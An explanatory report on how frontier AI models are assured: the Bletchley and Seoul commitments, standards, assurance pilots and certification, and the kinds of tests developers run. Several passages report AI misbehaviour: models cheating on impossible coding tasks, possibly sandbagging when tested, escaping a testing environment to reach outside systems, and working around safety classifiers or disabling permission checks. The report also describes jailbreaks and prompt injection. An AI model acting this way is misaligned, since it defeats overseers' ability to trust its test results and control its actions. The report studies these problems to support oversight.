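# AI assurance for frontier models: how their trustworthiness is measured, evaluated and communicated

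## What AI assurance means and what the Bletchley Declaration asked of developers

AI assurance is the practice of measuring an AI system, evaluating the results against a standard, and communicating how far people can trust the system. Companies can already buy it for tools that do one task, such as sifting job applications. Since 2023 governments have wanted something similar for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which people use for work as different as rewriting software and designing drugs. The best-known request is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union described what they expected of developers but did not settle how anyone would check whether developers met those expectations.

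### Three steps and a standard

The word "assurance" came from accountancy. In a financial audit, an accountant samples invoices and bank balances to find out what a company owns and owes, compares its accounts with accounting rules, and signs an opinion for lenders and shareholders, who then don't have to go through the invoices themselves. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), written for companies new to the subject, applied the same steps of measuring, evaluating and communicating to AI.

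In this scheme, measuring means gathering quantitative or qualitative data on how a system performs, and often obtaining documents on how the company designed and manages it. Evaluating means using that data to judge risks and impacts, for example against benchmarks in standards or regulators' guidance. Communicating can take the form of an internal report, a dashboard, a public statement or, eventually, a certificate. The goal is what the government calls justified trust, meaning confidence supported by the evidence.

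The middle step, evaluation, is the easiest to do in name only. A company can test a product at length and publish every result, but readers can't tell whether the results are good enough unless somebody has defined "good enough" beforehand. The UK government writes that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". By standards it means agreed technical documents from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). For a check on bias, such documents have to define bias for the case at hand and specify which processes the company should have, how to measure the bias, and how much of it is acceptable in a deployed system. Without that limit, an assessor can't pass or fail a system. The criteria can also be much looser than an ISO standard. The guide's examples include ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that an accredited outside body checks, but also a toolkit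 that a company may use to assess itself.

The guide's toolkit contains six techniques, and the government illustrates each with a short case.

| Technique | What it does | The guide's case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identifies what could go wrong in building or using a system, including bias, loss of privacy, misuse and damage to reputation | An online education company holds staff workshops and sends out questionnaires before it uses AI to personalise videos; its internal auditors then quantify the risks |
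| Impact assessment | Anticipates wider effects on the environment, equality, human rights or data protection | A waste company adapts a public questionnaire before it installs an AI sorting system, and publishes the results |
| Bias audit | Examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias | An outside auditor finds that a recruitment model favours candidates from one area, and an address may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability |
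| Compliance audit | Reviews whether a company follows its own policies, regulations and the law | A UK manufacturer that wants to sell abroad hires an outside firm to compare its products and processes with foreign rules |
| Conformity assessment | Shows that a product meets set requirements before it goes on the market, often through performance tests | An accredited body certifies a technology company's products and goes on checking them |
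| Formal verification | Establishes, often by mathematical proof, whether a system satisfies specific requirements | A bank and a consultancy check an updated model that helps to assess mortgage applications |

The cases feature unnamed companies and illustrate the methods, but give no evidence of how well they work. The government expects companies to combine a few techniques for a low-risk use and more for a high-risk one. Unlike a frontier model, each AI system described in the cases has a single job, whether picking videos, sorting waste, sifting applicants or helping with mortgages, so the assessor knows from the start what to test.

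### Frontier models, systems and applications

What counts as a frontier model changes over time. The countries at Bletchley defined the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", along with some narrow AI systems that could cause harm. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies adopted their own definition, which kept the comparison with the most advanced models but left out the narrow systems. Under either definition, an unchanged model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it two years later.

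Some lawmakers have preferred a fixed threshold for the amount of computation used in training, commonly 10^26 operations. That threshold is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now favours a threshold of 10^25. It thinks its own training is more efficient than its rivals', so the lower threshold would probably cover more of its models than of theirs, which makes the proposal more credible than most corporate advice on regulation.

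Other single numbers also have gaps. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model compresses text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. In that stage, a model learns to write code and solve science problems, among other things.

It also matters whether an assessor is examining a model, a system or an application. A model is the trained artefact. A system is a product that combines one or more models with an interface, filters and other software so that people can use them. The UK guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as the system that used it. An application is the use of a system in a particular setting, and the guide treats that setting (who relies on the output, who bears the liability) as something to assess separately.

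The distinction mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic released one model as two systems. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for requests about cyberattacks, about biology and chemistry, or from people trying to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older model answers instead. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of security specialists, had the cyber safeguards removed. One application was a migration across 50 million lines of code, which the payments company Stripe, an early customer, carried out in a day using Fable 5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an Anthropic announcement, shows the same arrangement still in place in November.

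Test results from one of these layers may not hold for another. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved, for instance by deceiving people, and reasonably inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. But when the company reported that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, the result was due to the classifiers. It applies only to the system with its classifiers on, in a test where nobody tried to get round them, and is not evidence that Mythos 5 would also fail. A reader who sees only "the model passed" can't tell whether the result applies to the underlying model or only to the system with its classifiers.

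### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before the summit, it encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies, a request set out in its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The main product of the first day was the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by governments to which no company was a party. James and Suleiman (2023) reported for Reuters, in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, that both the United States and China had agreed to it. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK government called the declaration a landmark agreement in its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

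*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is about two pages long and mostly concerns cooperation between states. The countries feared that people would deliberately misuse frontier models and that developers would fail to keep the models in line with human intent. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought "serious, even catastrophic, harm" was possible. They thought the risks arose partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

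The Bletchley Declaration discusses developers' responsibilities in one paragraph of two sentences, the first stronger than the second. In the first, the countries *affirm* that those who develop frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, especially where a system is unusually powerful and potentially harmful, including through systems for safety testing, evaluations, and "other appropriate measures". In the second, they *encourage* everyone involved to provide "transparency and accountability", as appropriate to the context, about their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities.

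The countries affirmed a responsibility to test, which is the measuring step of assurance, but they only encouraged developers to communicate, and only about their plans. Read literally, a developer could publish a careful testing plan, answer questions about it, never release a result, and still do what the countries encouraged in the second sentence. The paragraph leaves out the remaining step, evaluating in the guide's sense of judging against an agreed standard, because the "evaluations" it mentions are tests of what a model can do.

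The Bletchley Declaration affirms that developers have a responsibility to test their models, but this states an expectation and does not create a binding duty. Developers did not sign the Declaration, and it does not bind the countries that did. It names no standard that a model must meet, no body that would test it, and no penalty for a developer that refuses testing. The countries were aware of at least some of these gaps. They put "appropriate evaluation metrics" and tools for safety testing on their agenda for later work, and accepted that each country might regulate differently. No technical standard existed at the time, and it would be unfair to fault a two-day summit for not producing one.

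The UK government's guide of February 2024, published three months after the Declaration, says that the Declaration "recommended that firms implement assurance measures", including safety testing, evaluations, and accountability and transparency mechanisms. The Declaration uses neither the word "assurance" nor the word "recommend". By treating everything as a recommendation, the guide understates the strong responsibility that the Declaration affirmed and overstates what it only encouraged. The guide also changes the purpose of transparency. The Declaration encourages developers to be open about their plans to measure and mitigate harmful capabilities, whereas in the guide the transparency and accountability mechanisms are meant to do the measuring and mitigating. The guide is a convenient introduction for businesses and should not be read as a legal interpretation, but readers who know the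 Declaration only through it will think that the Declaration asked for a working programme of assurance.

### Government testing and the Seoul commitments

The Declaration did not say who would do the testing. A smaller group discussed this question on the summit's second day, and the UK government, as chair, published the result in a statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten countries and the European Union took part, along with ten companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China, which had agreed to the Declaration the day before, did not take part.

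The participants agreed that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that external evaluations take place before and after a model's release, with priority for capabilities that bear on national security and public safety. They planned to share results with other countries where a developer would release the model, and to work towards common methods and eventually common standards. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute to do such testing, with the first goal of having an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models. This went further than the Declaration because it gave at least one public body responsibility for testing. But the governments acted "depending on their circumstances" and under local law, and the statement did not oblige companies to hand over their models.

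Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the institute test their models before release, but three had yet to do so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cites in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute did get access later. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed that the institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, had made some progress towards breaking the model's safeguards in a brief test. Access still depended on permission, however. At some point the Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the British institute, but it had withdrawn the request by October 2026, according to The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

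On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen included Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a set of written rules on severe risks, before the next summit, in France. Other companies had joined by February 2025.

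The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces (2024), is much more specific than the Declaration. Companies committed to assess risks before deploying a model and, where appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose them, and describe what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they committed not to develop or deploy the model. The text also requires that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

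That line comes close to the missing second step, a criterion fixed in advance for judging results. The weakness is that each developer writes its own. Governments may have a say in the thresholds "as appropriate". Companies may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, though they should still share more of it with trusted bodies. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing the risks, so a developer that involved nobody could keep the promise by saying so.

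The promise to publish led developers to release safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers those that twelve developers published after the Seoul summit, and scores each against 65 criteria. New voluntary texts have continued to appear, most recently the Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation announced in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) after a meeting that King Charles convened. The Seoul frameworks differ from most voluntary texts because legislators have since drawn on them to write laws that bind developers.

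## Why a frontier model is harder to assure than a narrow system

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI system that checks chest X-rays of adults in its emergency department and flags any that seem to show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads those first. An assessor can measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of this narrow system with existing methods. Trying the same steps on a frontier model shows where they stop working.

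### A system that reads one kind of scan

The assessor can work out most of what to test from the description of the job, which specifies the images, the patients, the place and the person who acts on the result. Broken ribs and X-rays of children fall outside it. The assessor collects scans that represent the hospital's patients and machines, makes sure that the manufacturer did not use them in training, and asks experienced radiologists which ones show a collapsed lung. The numbers below are invented, for a test of 2,000 scans.

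| | System flags the scan | System does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung collapsed | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Lung not collapsed | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |

The system missed 10 of the 200 collapsed lungs (5%) and raised a false alarm on 90 of the 1,800 other scans (also 5%). Suppose the hospital and the manufacturer had agreed beforehand to accept at most 10% missed and 8% false alarms. With only 200 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%, but that is still under the 10% limit, so the system passes. If the limit for misses had been 7%, the result would have been inconclusive and the assessor would have needed more scans.

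The share of flags that are correct also depends on the mix of patients. In this test, one scan in ten shows a collapsed lung, and about two-thirds of the flags are correct. In a hospital where only one scan in a hundred shows a collapsed lung, the same error rates would make about five flags in six false, and radiologists would soon learn to ignore the flags.

After the purchase, the hospital watches for drift, a decline in accuracy as patients or equipment change. Each month it compares a sample of the system's results with the radiologists' final readings, and it repeats the test when it buys a new scanner. Radiologists disagree about borderline scans, but the assessment still ends in a pass or a fail that a second assessor could check.

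### No single use and no full list of abilities

An assessor can't define a single job for a frontier model, because the same model may summarise hospital letters and rewrite a bank's software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contrasts frontier AI, which companies are integrating into many critical sectors at once, with cars and aeroplanes, which engineers developed for well-defined domains. Without a defined use, the assessor can't assemble a representative test set. A developer could sample last month's conversations, but users will ask for different things once the model can operate a web browser. An assessor could average the scores from a hundred benchmarks, but a hospital couldn't use that average to estimate how many patients the model would miss, as it could with a 5% miss rate.

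The scan reader's manufacturer chose its two possible answers before training began. The developer of a frontier model chooses the data and the training methods, and then has to find out what the model has learned. Brundage and colleagues note that, other things being equal, the most capable systems are the least well understood because they are new. The assessor therefore has to search for abilities, which takes elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance out of it. A scan reader doesn't need this work. If the search finds nothing, either the model lacks the ability or the assessor put too little effort into elicitation.

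The table of results also does not account for people who want to cause harm. In the hospital, harm comes from errors, so a better score is always good news. With a frontier model, a better score can also mean that the model is more useful for causing harm. A high score on a test of laboratory biology is welcome to someone developing a vaccine but alarming to someone trying to prevent a biological attack. To interpret the score, the assessor has to know who can use the ability and how well the safeguards hold. Brundage and colleagues list cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale disinformation and fraud among the misuses that an audit should cover.

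Misuse also makes average error rates less useful, because attackers choose their requests to get past a model's safeguards, whereas patients don't choose their X-rays to fool the system that reads them. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Someone who learns from each refusal may need fewer attempts.

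### Severe failures and a system that keeps changing

The hospital could agree on an error limit because the harm from each error is serious but bounded. It can estimate how many collapsed lungs the system will miss in a year and compare that with how many its radiologists miss without it. There is no accepted figure for how many biological attacks a model may assist. The companies at Seoul promised to set thresholds for severe risks, but each sets its own. Even with an agreed figure, an assessor could not check it by counting failures, because a test of a few thousand cases will almost certainly include no failure that happens once in ten million uses.

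Monitoring helps less for the same reason. A hospital can find its missed scans, learn from them and adjust. Blocked attempts and near misses are worth recording because a developer can learn from them too, but it can't wait for a few catastrophes to estimate how often they happen.

In the hospital, drift comes mostly from changes in the patients, while the system stays the same. With a frontier model, the developer and its customers keep changing the system itself. Further training can alter the model. Even when the trained model stays the same, as it did in Fable 5 and Mythos 5, connecting one new tool or relaxing one filter can change what a user can do with it. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

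Testing the parts separately doesn't solve this, because parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by using other software) splits the work into many harmless-looking steps. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying abilities can keep the risk low. The scan reader also processes a test X-ray just like a patient's, whereas a frontier model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately do badly.

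### The developer becomes part of what is assured

The hospital can rely on its test results without knowing much about the manufacturer's security. If thieves copied the scan reader, the manufacturer would lose money but patients would be in little danger. Theft of a frontier model puts the public at risk, because anyone who has the weights (the numbers that training produced) can run the model without the public product's filters and monitoring. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen, and they think there have probably been other thefts that the public doesn't know about.

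Developers also keep many models that the public never sees, such as experimental versions, early builds for partners, and internal tools with broader permissions than anything on sale. An auditor who correctly finds that the best-known product is well controlled can still miss the riskiest system in the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had got out of a testing environment and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, as CFO Dive reported. An assessor who had examined only Anthropic's products for customers would have missed the problem.

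Most of these difficulties would be easier to handle with settled standards, especially agreed limits like the hospital's 10%. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described standards for outside assessment as at an early stage, though evolving quickly. Most assessments were done under confidential contracts written for each one. Two assessors could both report that a model was acceptable after testing different things to different depths, and an outsider could not compare their assessments.

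### The case for testing each application

Many assurers would object that this comparison is unfair to frontier models. A hospital only needs to trust one product, which has an intended use even if the model inside it does not. Once somebody has defined that use, assurers can apply much of the method used for the scan reader.

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes Singapore's 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which 17 organisations that had deployed applications built on generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot required an outside tester, an application in use or intended for use, and tests of the application rather than only the underlying model. The organisations cared most about accuracy and robustness, then about compliance with their industry's rules and about unsafe content. Because each organisation knew its users, it could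 specify what would count as a bad failure. For example, Fourtitude, which had a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities, worried about offending local religious, cultural and racial sensitivities, which a general benchmark would be unlikely to cover well.

One participant, Changi General Hospital, had an application similar to the scan-reading example. It summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for each patient. Its output was free text, which is harder to mark than a flag on an X-ray. A standard score for completeness might give every fact equal weight, but a summary of a colonoscopy report may be useless if it leaves out the number of polyps, however complete the rest is. Softserve, the testing firm, therefore also checked the intermediate steps. It compared the facts the model had extracted with a version prepared by a human expert, then applied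 the medical guideline's decision tree to those facts to see which recommendation should follow. Both checks had right and wrong answers and could be done with ordinary software, though they covered only part of the text's quality.

The pilot is better evidence that such testing is practical than that it makes products safe. The AI Verify Foundation and its parent, a government agency, did not ask to see the test results. Many tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most testers used only a few hundred cases. Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Almost all testers used a language model to grade at least some of the answers, so they also had to check the grader against human judgement.

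Other assurers start with how a company is run. The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. A certificate can show that someone is responsible for approving new systems and that the company has a process for handling risks. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it does not show how a particular system behaves. A hospital with faultless purchasing procedures could still buy a scan reader that misses too many collapsed lungs.

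AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, is meant to fill that gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched it in 2025. Outside auditors check a company's controls, while AIUC tests the agent every quarter and issues the certificate. In October 2026, AIUC announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination of a service company's general controls that many business customers already ask for. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the combination promising but warns that customers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broad endorsement. The warning is more persuasive than the praise because Desai runs a firm that sells AIUC-1 audits. The AICPA has also proposed new SOC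 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

The accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced in August that it had obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent that interviews its staff by voice to collect their expertise. The agent went through more than 900 tests, including attempts to make it invent facts or follow malicious instructions hidden in its input. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, but that the certificate did not remove the risk. The result is useful to KPMG's staff and clients, but KPMG did not name the model that the agent runs on, and tests of an interviewing agent show very little about what else that model could do.

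The best argument for working at this level is that a company can limit some harms without understanding the model. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that advises on financial regulation, gives the example of an agent that tries to make an unauthorised refund. The company restricts the agent to approved payment tools, caps the amounts and records every action, and an assessor then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. If the payment software rejects anything above the cap, it hardly matters whether the model misunderstood the customer, was tricked or had its own aim. For harms that have to pass through the product's tools, testing these controls may give stronger evidence than any test of the model alone. It helps much less when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon.

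### What a product inherits and who is responsible for it

A company that builds on a frontier model gets the model's hidden weaknesses along with its abilities, and usually has to rely on the developer's account of both. In the AIUC-1 requirements, for example, AIUC expects a company to assess the model it builds on by criteria such as data handling, security measures and compliance, and to keep records of the certificates it reviewed. As evidence on misuse for cyberattacks, AIUC mainly asks for the results of the developer's own tests of the model's offensive abilities and safeguards. An outside auditor can therefore certify the product while relying on the developer's report about itself for one of the gravest risks.

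This is sensible, because a firm selling a customer-service agent cannot run advanced hacking tests on somebody else's model. But the certificate therefore adds little independent evidence on that point. Zeltser makes the related criticism that documentation alone can satisfy AIUC-1's controls on safety and harm to society, so buyers should look at what the testers actually did. Singapore's work also largely omits these risks. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the draft guidelines that followed the pilot cover hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. These are sensible priorities for an airport chatbot, but they would not show a government whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen.

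Assurers who focus on model providers and those who focus on deployments disagree less than their emphasis suggests. AIUC, which discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, argues that assessing the model alone can't establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. It also says of checks on providers and checks on deployments that "Neither layer substitutes for the other." Brundage and colleagues, who include two people from AIUC, focus on developers. They hold that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system, but they still want separate assessments of high-risk uses. Both positions seem right, and together they imply that today's product certificates are provisional in one respect, since few of the underlying models have had such an audit.

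In practice, each party is responsible for what it controls. The developer controls training, the weights and the model's built-in safeguards, while the deployer, the organisation that puts a product to use, controls its purpose, data and permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, now publishes separate guidelines for the two roles, including *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). For a hospital with a report-summarising product like Changi's, the responsibilities would be divided roughly as follows.

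| Question | Who can best answer it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product extract the right facts from this hospital's reports? | The hospital and its tester | Local records, marked by clinicians |
| Can it open records or send messages that it shouldn't? | The hospital and the company that built the product | Permissions, attempted breaches and activity logs |
| Could the model help someone make a weapon, and do its safeguards hold? | The developer, or an outside assessor with access to the model | Tests of dangerous abilities and attacks on the safeguards |
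| Could someone steal the model? | The developer, or an outside assessor with access to the company | Inspection of its security |
| Has the model changed since the last test? | The developer, which has to notify the hospital | A record of versions, and new tests after a change |

A deployer can become a developer. Brundage and colleagues also count as a developer any company that significantly extends a frontier model's abilities, whether through further training or by adding major features such as tool use. A hospital that only writes instructions for the model remains a deployer. A software company that retrains the model to work unsupervised for days may have created abilities that the original developer never tested, so it can't rely on the original developer's test results.

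The last row of the table depends on the developer's cooperation, which a hospital can't always count on. AIUC lists a change of model version or safety settings among the events that should make a deployer reassess its product, and wants developers to give notice of such changes. It would usually accept new tests of only the affected parts if the deployer can show that the rest hasn't changed. That may be easy for a scan reader, but when a frontier model is updated, the deployer often can't tell which parts of its behaviour have changed, so repeating the whole test is safer.

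Product-by-product assurance can also miss faults in a model that many companies share. AIUC recommends that financial institutions and their regulators keep track of these shared dependencies, because one fault could affect all the institutions at once. Suppose fifty hospitals build products on one model and each product passes a test of a few hundred cases. A fault that appears once in 100,000 summaries would probably escape all fifty tests and then reach patients at every hospital. The developer, or an assessor working with it, could look for that fault once for all the hospitals, with far more tests and with access to the model that no hospital has.

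## What tests of frontier models measure and how reliable they are

A developer needs the right kind of test and a great many trials to find a fault that appears once in 100,000 uses. Developers and government institutes mostly run four kinds of test on frontier models.

| Kind of test | What goes in | What the tester scores | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Tasks from a harmful field, such as breaking into a practice computer, with tools and a time limit | Whether the model completes each task | A success rate, to compare with other models or with human experts |
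| Uplift study | Two groups of people with the same assignment, only one of which may use the model | The quality of each person's work, against a marking scheme | The difference between the groups |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | Attacks by people or by other AI models | Whether an attack gets a harmful response, and how harmful it is | A success rate, or a description of the worst attack that worked |
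| Behaviour, or alignment | Situations in which the model could cheat, deceive or exceed its instructions | What the model does, often as judged by another model | A rate for each kind of misbehaviour |

### Dangerous capabilities and help to people

Hacking is one of the easier dangerous abilities to test, because a tester can build a practice target and check whether the model got in. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester describes a fictional scenario, points the model at a target machine and asks it to retrieve a secret text, the flag. Marking needs no judgement because the model either returns the flag or doesn't. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers four sets of cyber tests, including one built around the Firefox 147 browser.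 Mythos 5.1, which has the looser safeguards of the two, did substantially better than Anthropic's Opus 5 on almost all of them.

Most capability tests are scored as a percentage. In June 2026, Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond, a set of programming tasks, and the older Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, according to Digital Applied's (2026) review of the 319-page system card for Fable 5. The gap between two models on the same test is more informative than either score, because 29.3% of one author's tasks can't be converted into a share of all the programming people might want done. Readers can misread percentage scores on hacking tests in the same way.

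A high score also doesn't show whether a person could do anything with the model's answers. Uplift studies test this directly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes Anthropic's study of biological weapons planning. Groups of 8 to 10 contracted participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring such a weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps. The institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, listed no such trial for the six other companies it looked at.

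Trials with groups of this size can detect only large effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine people without the model average 30 marks out of 100 and nine people with it average 50, and that scores within each group typically vary by about 20 marks (the standard deviation). The measured uplift is 20 marks, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to about 40. The result is compatible with a model that gives no help and with one that more than doubles a novice's score. The trial also scores only written plans, so it can't show whether the participants could have carried out the laboratory work, or what a determined group would have achieved in six months.

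Developers therefore judge a model by combining trials with other evidence. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but thought the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons. It said that judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. By September, Anthropic assumed that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the open question was whether the model could replace rare experts. That is harder to study with a trial, because a tester would have to recruit two groups of rare experts.

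### Safeguards and behaviour

Red-teamers act as attackers, and many of them look for jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic had staff and outsiders attack Fable 5.1, and reported no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity". That finding doesn't rule out milder jailbreaks. When tested with single harmful requests that used no jailbreak, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the answers, so a customer who builds a product without them can't count on the same improvement.

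Other attackers target the user through prompt injection. They hide instructions in material the model reads while it works, such as a web page or a code file, hoping the model will obey them. Digital Applied reports that the June card gives a success rate of 0.41% for such attacks on the new model in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Each scenario had 200 attempts, and the attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker could change approach after a failure.

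For behaviour, a tester sets up a temptation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April release, includes coding problems that have no legitimate solution. An honest model reports that it can't solve them, while a dishonest one rigs its code to pass the automatic check. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises part of the card, gives the rates:

| Test and model | Cheated with no special instruction | Cheated when told not to |
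|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible coding problems, Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen, Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen, Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than its predecessor in every comparison and responded better to instructions, but it still cheated on one impossible coding problem in five after being told not to. In the screen tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction than without it. That might be a real quirk of the model, but with so few tasks it could equally be chance. The rates cover only impossible tasks, which most users seldom set, so 37.5% is not the share of ordinary work in which the model cheats.

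Developers can supplement staged tests with records of real use. In internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and in each one the model was trying to finish the user's task. Monitoring real use avoids the artificiality of a test, but it finds only what the monitor can detect. Readers also need the total number of completions to interpret the percentage, since 0.01% of ten million is 1,000.

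### Elicitation and the meaning of a low score

Testers can elicit a model's best performance by rewriting the instructions, supplying software tools, allowing more time, or training the model further on similar tasks. Many also use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards, because refusals would otherwise count as failures and make a capable model look incapable.

The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its score, even though its ability stays the same. A model that solves a certain hacking task one time in ten scores 10% with a single try, but with ten independent tries it succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. An attacker can see at once whether a break-in worked and discard nine failures, so 65% is the relevant figure for that use. For a company that would act on the model's answer without checking it, the relevant figure is 10%.

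A model that succeeds at a task in a capability test has shown that it can do it, provided that nobody leaked the answer. Failure is weaker evidence, because even a hundred failures show only that the model didn't do the task with those prompts and tools in the time allowed. After release, thousands of people will try other prompts, and some may connect the model to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. If the testers made only a weak attempt to elicit a capability, a low score therefore proves very little about what the model can do for other users.

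Testers can make a low score more convincing by raising the budget of time and attempts until the score stops improving, showing that the same set-up succeeds on tasks the model is known to be able to do, and reporting how many days skilled people spent improving the set-up. Even then, a method nobody tried might have produced a higher score. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the abilities its sabotage tests measured. Developers should include such caveats more often, because they help readers judge how much weight to give low scores.

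Uplift studies also need elicitation, but the tester has to get the best performance out of a person and a model together. Someone who has never used a frontier model may gain little from it in two days but much more after a month's practice.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a tester sends 300 harmful requests to a system and the system refuses every one. The failure rate in the test is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the system fails at a rate *f*, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

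(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For a small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is very close to −*f*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 trials with no failures, the rule gives a bound of 1%.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that the bound allows in ten million uses |
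|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

If the true failure rate were 1%, a tester would see 300 clean trials in a row only about one time in twenty. The 1% is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. Lowering the bound requires more trials. For a failure that would be intolerable even once in a million uses, the tester would need about three million clean trials.

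The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. A tester who writes 10 requests and rephrases each of them 30 times has run 300 trials, but if the system handles all versions of a request alike, the evidence is closer to that of 10 trials, for which the bound is about 26%. If all the requests are in English, the bound doesn't apply to requests in Thai.

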